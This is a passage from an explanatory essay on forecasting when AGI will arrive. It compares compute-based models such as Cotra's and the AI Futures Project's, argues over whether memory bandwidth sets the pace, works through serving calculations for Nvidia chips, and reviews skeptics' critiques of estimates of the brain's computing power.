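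Other critics had found weaknesses in Cotra's model before the data came in. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, thought it overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates. Fixing a rate at 1.3, for example, leaves out the possibility that it is 3. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole calculation depended on one or two inputs, chiefly the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and briefly mentioned algorithmic progress as another weak point.

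Readers of the review also disputed whether the bad input was the real cause. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had favored a moderate-sounding date, and that Cotra might have adjusted something else if the algorithmic figure had been higher. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because only one suitable study existed. The commenter pointed to her 2022 revision, which listed about five changes that shortened the forecast, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. The exchange suggests that a careful forecaster could have reached dates at least a decade apart with the same model, though it does not establish bias.

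### METR's time horizon as a requirement

Cotra took her requirement from biology, but the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, bases its requirement on the measured performance of existing models. In 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027.

These forecasts rely heavily on work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR also publishes time horizons for an 80% success rate.

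The AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, turns that measurement into a date. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The forecasters relate past time horizons to effective compute, then choose the horizon they think an Automated Coder would need, which gives the effective compute required. They project effective compute from trends in physical compute and human research labor, and allow for AI speeding up the research itself. The forecast date is when the projection reaches the required level.

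AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, partly because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. By April 2026 they were moving the date earlier. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group cut its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one.

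As a simplified example, suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of three hours, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a horizon of three working years takes 11 doublings, or about five years at 5.5 months each. Lowering the target to one working year shortens the wait by about nine months, and cutting the doubling time to four months shortens it by about 16 months. Both changes together reduce it to just over three years. In the actual model, the forecasters also expect the doublings to come faster over time.

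Time-horizon measurements are now reaching their limit. METR (2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To predict when models will manage a year of work, forecasters must therefore extrapolate from measurements that are reliable only up to about two working days.

### Replacing the time horizon

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised two further objections to their own method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They did not know what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will accelerate, and the answer can change the date a great deal. In August they therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift.

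Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The simplest version of the method assumes that the gain (the uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028.

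The forecast date depends on today's uplift, which is uncertain. A survey of Anthropic employees gave an average uplift of 4. Starting from that value, with the same doubling time, moves the date to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030.

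The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. So far, the leading developer's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just automated coding.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found mildly encouraging. The project assumes in its forecasts that companies go as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention or voluntary slowdown. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, reported that the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for factors outside the model.

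Physical compute still matters in these forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They expected growth in training compute and human labor to slow, which would slow progress unless AI made up the difference. Halstead described the model's input data as rough and said nobody had updated them since December.

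### The November 2026 forecasts

On November 5 METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. They concluded that progress there, as measured by test scores, was roughly twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

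Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier. They focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI good enough that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, every forecaster in the group expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

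Their second milestone is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI, a higher bar than doing most intellectual work at human level. The forecasters gave it between a 35% and a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so some of their medians are in 2027 and others are later.

They reached the 2027 date for the Superhuman AI Researcher by several methods:

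| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup from AI by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
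| Davidson's simple feedback model | sometime in 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of AI's help | mid-2028 |

These results are less independent than they look in the table. Several depend on data from Anthropic, and the research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The February date is based on a 1.7-fold speedup, which is Lifland and colleagues' reading of the METR report. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. To get the new date, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the speedup. The median therefore comes from a small set of cases that had very low probability in the model, and the forecasters have not settled why the model was wrong. When they also required the speedup to have been 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later. They published quickly and warned of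 possible errors.

The underlying evidence is also hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying it was proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

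Mowshowitz, who shares much of the group's concern, considers 2027 somewhat less likely than not. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he wrote that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028. The writer Ramez Naam disagrees more fundamentally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend implied. A few months of data from one company cannot settle the question, but they measure the kind of work the forecasts are about.

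Other forecasters generally give later dates. Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026 and found that the central estimates of compute-based models and prediction markets were in the 2030s.

### Memory in these models

None of these models has a separate input for memory. Genewein and colleagues multiply hardware price-performance, investment and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's four main inputs were the compute requirement, the price of compute, spending and algorithmic progress. In its August account of its model, the AI Futures Project forecasts effective compute from physical compute, human labor and the automation of research, and does not mention memory.

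Memory can affect the dates in compute-based forecasts indirectly. If HBM becomes more expensive, a dollar buys fewer FLOP. If an HBM shortage limits AI chip shipments, training compute grows more slowly. But a model that counts only FLOP doesn't account for whether a machine has enough memory to hold or run the system. In such a model, the H100 and H200 are equivalent, even though the H200 has more memory. Nor would the forecast change if a new algorithm saved memory without reducing the number of operations.

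Epoch AI's new index of inference capacity counts memory, but it measures the capacity to run models, while the requirements in these forecasts are for training them.

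## The case that memory sets the pace

Some computer architects and AI researchers think forecasts that count only FLOP overlook the main constraint on computing. They argue that moving numbers to the arithmetic units now takes more time and energy than the arithmetic itself. The gap between how fast chips calculate and how fast memory can supply them with data is widening, and engineers call it the memory wall. If the memory wall limits AI, forecasts that extend the growth in FLOP/s use the wrong trend, and forecasts based on memory would give a later date for artificial general intelligence.

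### Thirty years of warnings

In a talk at the Hot Chips conference, Kruger (2008) traced the idea to the computer scientist John Backus, who in 1977 named the channel between processor and memory the "von Neumann bottleneck". The phrase "memory wall" came later, from a short note by two computer scientists at the University of Virginia. Wulf and McKee (1994), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, considered a processor with a cache, a small and fast memory that keeps recently used data close by. If the cache holds what a program wants, the access takes one cycle of the processor's clock. Otherwise the processor waits for DRAM. With p as the share of accesses that the cache can satisfy:

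**average access time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × DRAM time**

"Hitting the Memory Wall", a 1995 paper by Wulf and McKee, assumes that one instruction in five refers to memory. Once the average access takes more than five cycles, memory alone determines how fast the program runs, and a faster processor doesn't help. Processor speed was improving by 80% a year, doubling every 14 months, while DRAM speed improved by 7% a year, doubling every ten years. For a cache that misses 1% of the time, with a miss initially taking four cycles, Wulf and McKee calculated an average access time of 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. They concluded that programs would reach the memory limit in less than a decade.

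Wulf and McKee added that every earlier prediction of a halt in computer performance had been wrong, and said theirs probably was too. General-purpose computers kept getting faster. HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) attributes this to caches, which grew from kilobytes to megabytes and became much more sophisticated.

In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, Anton Ertl found a deeper error in Wulf and McKee's argument. They had assumed a constant miss rate because even a perfect cache must fetch each piece of data once. But the number of first fetches depends on how much memory a program uses, and hardly at all on how many instructions it executes. A program that works on the same data for an hour makes those fetches only once, which takes a few seconds at most. Ertl accepted that some programs hit the memory wall, but denied that every program must.

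Language models are close to the worst case for Ertl's defense. An H100 has about 50 megabytes of cache, less than a thousandth of what a 70-billion-parameter model needs. By the time the chip finishes the last layer, the first layer is no longer in the cache, so the chip has to fetch it again for the next token. Language models normally run with the repeated fetching that Wulf and McKee wrongly expected of all software.

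### How far memory has fallen behind

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, measured the gap again for the server hardware used in AI. Over 20 years, peak arithmetic speed rose 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold. Their rates convert to doubling times as follows:

| Quantity | Growth per two years | Doubling time | Wait for a thousandfold increase |
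|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3.0 | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 | 2.9 years | 29 years |
| Bandwidth of links between chips | 1.4 | 4.1 years | 41 years |

The ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth doubled about every 2.2 years. If AGI needed a thousand times the bandwidth of today's best chip, a forecaster who used the arithmetic trend would predict its arrival about 17 years too early.

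The 20-year averages don't show when the gap opened. Nvidia's specifications for its leading chips, as first launched, give two ratios. The first is Moravec's, the bytes of memory a machine has for each operation it performs per second, which he put at about one. The second is the bytes it can move to or from memory for each operation. All speeds below are for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Bytes held per operation a second | Bytes moved per operation |
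|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21 | 16 | 732 | 0.00075 | 0.035 |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 16 | 900 | 0.00013 | 0.0072 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 40 | 1,555 | 0.00013 | 0.0050 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 80 | 3,350 | 0.00008 | 0.0034 |
| GB300, one processor (2025) | 2,500 | 288 | 8,000 | 0.00012 | 0.0032 |
| Rubin (2026) | about 4,000 | 288 | 22,000 | 0.00007 | 0.0055 |

AI chips now hold roughly a ten-thousandth of the memory that Moravec's ratio implies. But the capacity ratio last fell steeply in 2017, when Nvidia added units that only multiply matrices. Since then it has fluctuated around 0.0001 with no clear trend, and the bandwidth ratio has risen again with Rubin.

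This comparison slightly understates how far memory lags behind compute, because developers increasingly run models with 4-bit numbers, and Rubin can perform about 35,000 trillion operations a second on those. Smaller numbers also take less bandwidth, so a fairer measure is how many operations a chip can perform for each number it fetches from memory. The V100 could perform about 280 with 16-bit numbers, and Rubin can perform about 800 with 4-bit ones. By this measure the gap is still widening, but it has taken about six years to double instead of 2.2. Extending the 20-year trend into the 2030s will therefore probably exaggerate the gap.

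Part of the gap is also a design choice. Gholami and colleagues observe that chipmakers have concentrated on peak arithmetic performance, often by simplifying the memory system, and that they could give up some of that performance for a better balance. Moravec thought buyers kept speed and memory in proportion by spending their next dollar on whichever they lacked. If AI companies now lack memory, their spending should push chipmakers toward more bandwidth, and the jump in bandwidth from GB300 to Rubin fits that explanation.

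### Why every token waits for memory

*LLM inference speed of light* (2024) explains that an H100 serving a single user is idle most of the time because it does only one multiplication and one addition with each parameter it reads. The chip could do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

Gholami and colleagues compared GPT-2, which generates text one token at a time, with BERT-Base, a model of similar size that takes in a whole passage at once. The two models performed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer on the same processor because it had to read far more from memory. It therefore performed fewer operations per byte read, a ratio they call arithmetic intensity. Their tests served one request at a time on an ordinary Intel processor. They note that the result may not hold when a machine serves many requests together or reads a long prompt,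 since it then uses each parameter it fetches in more operations.

The standard remedy is to serve many users together, so that they share each read of the parameters. With one-byte parameters and 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 needs about 150 users at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. Users cannot share the KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that the model rereads for each new one, because each user has a different conversation. For each token of context, Meta's Llama 3 70B stores two sets of 128 numbers for each of 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, which takes about 330,000 bytes at two bytes per number.

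Memory capacity then limits how far batching can go. One H100 holding 70 gigabytes of parameters has 10 gigabytes left, enough for about 30,000 tokens of cache. Among 150 users, that is 200 tokens each, less than a page of text. An H200 would have seven times as much room for cache.

Eight H100s working together have 570 gigabytes left over for the cache, enough to give each of the 150 users a context of about 11,500 tokens. But the cache also takes time to read. Reading all 640 gigabytes takes 24 milliseconds at the chips' combined bandwidth, while the arithmetic takes three or four. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for most of each pass, and each user gets at most 42 tokens a second, no matter how fast the arithmetic is.

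GPUs are good at hiding memory latency, the wait for an individual item to arrive, because they can switch to other work in the meantime. This does not increase memory bandwidth, the amount of data that gets through per second. The computer architect John Hennessy (2026) makes the same point about massive parallelism in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, his slides for a January 2026 talk.

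Many of the largest models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The parameters a token uses are called the active parameters, and for a single user the chip must read only those. In a large batch, though, different tokens use different experts, and together they use nearly all of the model. The company must therefore hold all the parameters in memory and read most of them on every pass, although the arithmetic grows only with the active ones.

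### Where memory limits training

Waiting for HBM slows training much less. A training run processes millions of tokens at once, so the chip uses each parameter many times after fetching it.

Capacity is not the obstacle for large developers either. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) assumes that training takes 8 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 4.2 trillion parameters would need 34 terabytes, the memory of about 420 H100s, and leading developers were already training on tens of thousands. According to the paper, memory and compute come in a fixed ratio on Nvidia's systems, so a buyer who wants more memory must also buy more compute. Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, sells memory separately, up to 1,200 terabytes for one machine. This option is most useful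 to someone training a very large model on few chips. Frontier developers buy so many chips for compute that they get enough memory with them.

Engineers can also save memory by discarding some of a training run's intermediate results and recalculating them later. Gholami and colleagues report that this can cut the memory needed by up to a factor of five for 20% more compute.

Moving data between chips is a more serious limit. A model spread over thousands of chips has to exchange partial results constantly, over the links that have improved most slowly. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a paper on the next decade of AI hardware, predicts that the delay, bandwidth and coordination of these links will become the dominant limits as models spread over more chips. A count of peak FLOP/s leaves out this overhead, which grows with the size of the cluster.

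Token speed also limits training during reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems and the developer adjusts it based on the results, so most of the work is generating text. Suppose each attempt takes 100,000 tokens and each round of attempts starts only when the previous one ends. At 80 tokens a second, a round takes 21 minutes and about 6,200 rounds fit into 90 days. At 30 tokens a second, only about 2,300 fit. Buying more chips allows more attempts in each round but does not shorten the rounds. As developers move more of their training to this stage, memory bandwidth will have more influence on how quickly models improve.

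### Dettmers and Fu

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, draws the boldest conclusion from limits like these. Dettmers (2025) argues that people who forecast AGI treat hardware as an abstraction. He says they share a fundamental misunderstanding because they overlook that "computation is physical" (quoted in *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, 2025).

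The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), on which Dettmers debated the question, describes his argument as resting on memory movement and the von Neumann bottleneck. His core claim there is that GPUs will not improve meaningfully. Moving data certainly has a physical price. In figures by the engineer Mark Horowitz that Hennessy reproduces, one access to off-chip DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules of energy, compared with about one for a 16-bit multiplication. (HBM sits closer to the processor and uses less energy per bit than the memory in those figures.)

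His opponent on the podcast was Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, who leads the team at Together AI that writes the low-level programs GPUs run. Fu had replied to Dettmers within a week in an essay, "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his case. State-of-the-art training runs often achieve only about 20% of their chips' theoretical arithmetic throughput, and models in use often achieve less than 10%. Fu thinks better software, designed together with the hardware, could yield another order of magnitude. He also calls current models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on old chips and they did not yet reflect the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest ones.

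Both men are partly describing the same fact. In the eight-chip example, the arithmetic units are idle more than 80% of the time even with perfect software, so utilization below 10% is roughly what one would expect. Software can recover that loss only by moving less data. FlashAttention, Fu's best-known work, made attention faster by cutting the traffic to and from HBM. The room for improvement he sees in running models is therefore evidence for the memory wall as well as a reason to think that engineers can push it back.

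Training has room to use chips more efficiently, but the gain is limited. Going from 20% utilization to 40% would double useful compute once, which is worth three or four months at the growth rate of effective compute in *From AGI to ASI*. Dettmers's claim that AGI "will not happen" is harder to defend, because it goes well beyond what the argument about memory can support. Memory bandwidth, the resource he considers decisive, is still improving. Rubin moves 2.75 times as much data per second as the GB300 processor released a year earlier, though whether buyers also get more bandwidth per dollar depends on prices. Even if chips did stop improving, companies could still build more of them and find better algorithms.

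### The largest model a company can serve

A company can also use the token-speed limit to calculate the largest model its hardware can run at the speed it wants to offer users. It can then compare that size with the size that would make the best use of its training compute. If the hardware limit is lower, memory is the binding constraint.

The target here is 80 tokens a second. Companies commonly use speculative decoding, in which a lightweight predictor guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. If that yields three tokens per pass, each pass can take 37.5 milliseconds. The calculation also assumes that 4-bit parameters fill half of the memory and the KV cache fills the rest.

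The chips must be close together, in one scale-up system, to read their shares of the model in parallel. Such a system might be a server of 8 H100s or a rack of 72 newer processors. A model too big for one system can run on several in a pipeline. The first system processes the first layers, passes its result to the second, and starts on another batch of users.

Let T be the time a chip takes to read its whole HBM, and N the number of systems in the pipeline. A token passes through all N systems, and in each it waits for the parameters, which takes half of T. It also waits for the KV cache of the users in its batch. They are only one Nth of all users, so over the whole pipeline the cache adds another half of T:

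**time per pass = N × T/2 + T/2 = (N + 1) × T/2**

An H100 reads its 80 gigabytes of memory in 24 milliseconds. Two servers take 36 milliseconds, just inside the limit, and three take 48, which exceeds it. Two servers have 1.28 terabytes of memory between them, and half of that holds 1.28 trillion parameters at two parameters per byte.

For the other side of the comparison, suppose a developer trained its 2024 model on 32,000 H100s for three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. That is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each active parameter and each token of text:

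**training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × tokens**

Extrapolating from published experiments gives a best ratio of about 120 training tokens per active parameter for a mixture-of-experts model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones. To make the best use of that compute, the developer should then train a model with about 530 billion active parameters, and 4.2 trillion in total, on 64 trillion tokens. The hardware of the time could serve only 1.3 trillion parameters at the target speed, less than a third as many.

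The conclusion for 2024 does not depend on the exact ratio. The ideal model would have 6 trillion parameters at 60 tokens per parameter and 3 trillion at 240, both well over the limit. But developers of the largest models rarely publish their parameter counts, so outsiders cannot check whether the 2024 models were within that limit.

The same calculation gives different results for later hardware. Figures from 2027 on are based on announced specifications and guesses. They assume that one developer devotes 1 gigawatt of computing to pretraining a 2027 model and 3 gigawatts to a 2028 model, and that fresh training text runs out at 200 trillion tokens. Past that point, a developer would both repeat some text and use a larger model.

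| Model year | System for serving | T (milliseconds) | Systems in pipeline | Most parameters servable (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters it calls for (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 server | 24 | 2 | 1.3 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | H100 server | 24 | 2 | 1.3 | 2 × 10^26 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | GB200 rack | 24 | 2 | 27 | 6 × 10^26 | 7 |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 36 | 1 | 20 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 10 |
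| 2027 | Rubin rack | 13 | 4 | 83 | 6 × 10^27 | 30 |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks | 13 | 4 | 442 | 2 × 10^28 | 240 |
| 2029 | Feynman, 8 linked Kyber racks | 16 | 3 | about 1,700 | 8 × 10^28 | 650 |

The last column assumes eight total parameters per active one through 2027 and 30 from 2028. A higher ratio makes better use of training compute but takes more memory. At 30 to 1, a 2027 model would have 96 trillion parameters, slightly more than the hardware can hold. From 2028 the 30-to-1 models fit with room to spare, so training compute is again the limit, and it remains the limit if the projection is extended to 2031.

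This calculation starts from memory but supports only part of the case that memory sets the pace. It treats 2024 as an exception, when training compute had grown tenfold in a year and the systems for serving models had hardly changed. Then the move from 8-chip servers to 72-processor racks multiplied the memory in one system by more than 20. Memory within a scale-up system grows in large, irregular jumps, and a forecaster who averaged only single-chip capacity would have missed the largest jump.

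The limit also depends on the speed required and the hardware used. At 31 tokens a second instead of 80, a pipeline of seven H100 servers is fast enough and has room for 4.5 trillion parameters, so it was possible to serve the ideal 2024 model, but slowly. Not every company depends on Nvidia, either. Google's Ironwood system, in its smallest configuration, links 256 chips with about 50 terabytes of memory in total, more than twice as much as a GB300 rack.

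### If the Kyber racks are late

The 2028 figure depends on Kyber, Nvidia's planned rack design, which would combine 144 Rubin Ultra processors and 110 terabytes of HBM in one system. There are secondhand reports that SemiAnalysis expects another delay and that Kyber will not ship with Rubin Ultra as planned. These reports are weak evidence on their own, but even without another delay, 2028 looks early for widespread use. Nvidia's GB200 racks came out in 2024, and companies did not run them at gigawatt scale until 2026. If Kyber launches in 2027, the same lag would put gigawatt-scale use in late 2028 or 2029.

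Without Kyber, a 2028 model would have to run on ordinary Rubin racks, which can serve 83 trillion parameters at the target speed, too few for the 240-trillion-parameter model. A developer could go back to eight total parameters per active one. The same training compute would then call for a model of about 75 trillion parameters, which would just fit. The developer would lose the benefit of the higher ratio, which was about a factor of two in effective compute in the same experiments. Memory would remain the limit for another year or so, but the loss would be modest because effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

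### Spreading one model over many servers

The calculation assumes that chips can share the work on a layer only inside one scale-up system. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, seems to have disproved that. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's smallest setup for generating tokens with it used 320 GPUs in 40 separate servers, with a different expert on most of the GPUs. The GPUs had 25.6 terabytes of memory in total, and the parameters, at one byte each, took up less than 3% of it. If ordinary networking can join 40 servers in this way, the memory of one server hardly limits model size, and H100s could have served a model far larger than 1.3 trillion parameters in 2024.

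One answer is that the method requires design constraints that the largest models probably cannot meet. Every layer of experts requires two exchanges over the network, one to send each token to its experts and one to collect the results. V3 has 58 such layers, so a pass involves 116 exchanges. To fit them into 37.5 milliseconds, each must take less than about a third of a millisecond, even if nothing else takes any time. DeepSeek also designed the model around its network, limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. A bigger model would usually have more layers and larger messages to send.

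That answer is plausible, but it is a judgment about engineering, and nobody has published a test at several trillion parameters. A third of a millisecond is difficult but possible for a network between servers. DeepSeek's example shows that the memory of a scale-up system is not a hard limit on model size. A company that exceeds that memory accepts slower responses, a higher cost per token or a design built around the network. How much it would have to give up depends on the bandwidth of links between chips, the slowest-growing of the three quantities that Gholami and colleagues measured.

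## The case that no hardware trend can date AGI

Skeptics reject the assumption that some hardware trend leads to AGI, which forecasters make whether they extend trends in FLOP or in bytes. Many skeptics expect AGI eventually and accept that chips will keep improving, but they argue that nobody knows how much hardware AGI needs. Some also argue that no amount would be enough without new ideas.

### Moravec's 1988 forecast

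Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 1990s, argues that no hardware trend can date AGI in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined conversations with forecasters. He begins with Hans Moravec, who estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, a tenth of his 1998 figure. Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain before 2010. The hardware came early. Moravec later recalled that several supercomputers had passed 10^13 by the early 2000s, and that Virginia Tech did so in 2004 for about $6 million by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers. Human-level AI had still not arrived by 2010.

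Yudkowsky has his imaginary Moravec predict "strong AI" for about 2010, which is harsher than the record supports. The real Moravec gave that date for supercomputer hardware. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he says his earlier book predicted that $10,000 personal computers would reach humanlike performance in forty years, which means 2028, a date that has not yet passed.

The hardware for the 2028 forecast also came early, at least in speed. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reports that a V100 chip cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times the requirement in the 1988 book. But the original V100 had 16 gigabytes of memory, far short of the 10 terabytes that the forecast machine needed at Moravec's ratio of one byte for each operation per second.

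Moravec's expected dates moved back a long way over his career:

| Written | Operations a second | Machine | Humanlike performance expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10^12 | crash program costing billions | in as little as 10 years |
| About 1980 | 10^12 | multimillion-dollar computer | in 20 years |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | in 40 years |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | in 40 years |

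Between 1978 and 1998 his forecast date slipped by 50 years, from 1988 to 2038, mostly because he changed what he was forecasting. He lowered the target price by a factor of a few million, which adds more than 30 years at an 18-month doubling time, and raised the requirement a hundredfold, which adds another ten.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, thought $1,000 was much too strict a target. A machine that does the work of someone paid $50 an hour and lasts three years should be worth about $1 million. Grace (2015) calculated that hardware matching Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power cost about $3 an hour to run, and that it had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. She pointed out that if the world had passed human-level hardware without incident, as it had by Moravec's estimate, hardware could not be overwhelmingly important.

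### Why a brain may be the wrong yardstick

Yudkowsky's main argument would apply even if Moravec had measured the brain perfectly. He breaks the arrival date of AGI into three factors. The first is how much computing power is available, which forecasters can graph. The second is how much researchers know about building minds, which is much harder to graph. The third is how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing". As knowledge grows, AGI takes less computing power, and at some point the growing supply of hardware is enough. One can therefore expect AGI eventually without being able to say when.

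The brain gives a single data point about the third factor, for a design that evolution produced without any knowledge. Yudkowsky argues that engineers will use computation so differently that the comparison is worthless. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

Yudkowsky also gives reasons to think a machine could manage with less computation than a brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A fast processor can do 1,000 parallel steps one after another, but 1,000 slow processors can't in general match its speed on 1,000 steps that depend on each other. Synapses are also noisy, and it takes many of them to do exact arithmetic that a few transistors do easily. None of this implies that the first AGI will need less computation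 than a brain, and Yudkowsky thinks it could need either more or less.

The comparison with electricity goes too far, because developers have reliably made models better by training them with more compute, while a computer's power draw is almost no guide to how capable its software is. But the compute needed for a given result isn't fixed. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as *From AGI to ASI* estimates, the requirement falls by a factor of about 59,000 in a decade. An estimate of the brain's computing power is therefore not enough to work out how much compute AGI would need in a given year.

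Ajeya Cotra's model did assume that the compute required would fall as algorithms improved. Yudkowsky replied that a steady rate of improvement does not describe how AI advances. If better algorithms merely halved the compute needed every two or three years, he argued, researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the 2016 program that beat a world-class player. He found that absurd because he thought no such multiple would have been enough with the older methods.

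### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to find out how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain does. He compares the task to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build the bridge, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

He gives most weight to a calculation from the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and on the estimates he finds most plausible each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals through synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives:

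**(10^13 to 10^15 signals a second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s**

The range also covers various models of what makes a neuron fire and, he thinks, of how the brain learns. Bostrom's 1998 estimate assumed 100 signals a second through each synapse, at least a hundred times as many.

Carlsmith also reworked Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he notes that the retina can anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting, as well as detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The factor for scaling from retina to brain could range from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether it is based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

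| Estimate | What it counts | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, rescaled by Carlsmith | edge and motion detection | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Carlsmith, preferred range | signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Moravec (1998) | retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, cited by Grace | imitation of the brain's functions | 10^16 |
| Neural-network models of the retina, rescaled by Carlsmith | predicted output of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
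| Sandberg and Bostrom, three levels of detail | biological simulation | 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 |

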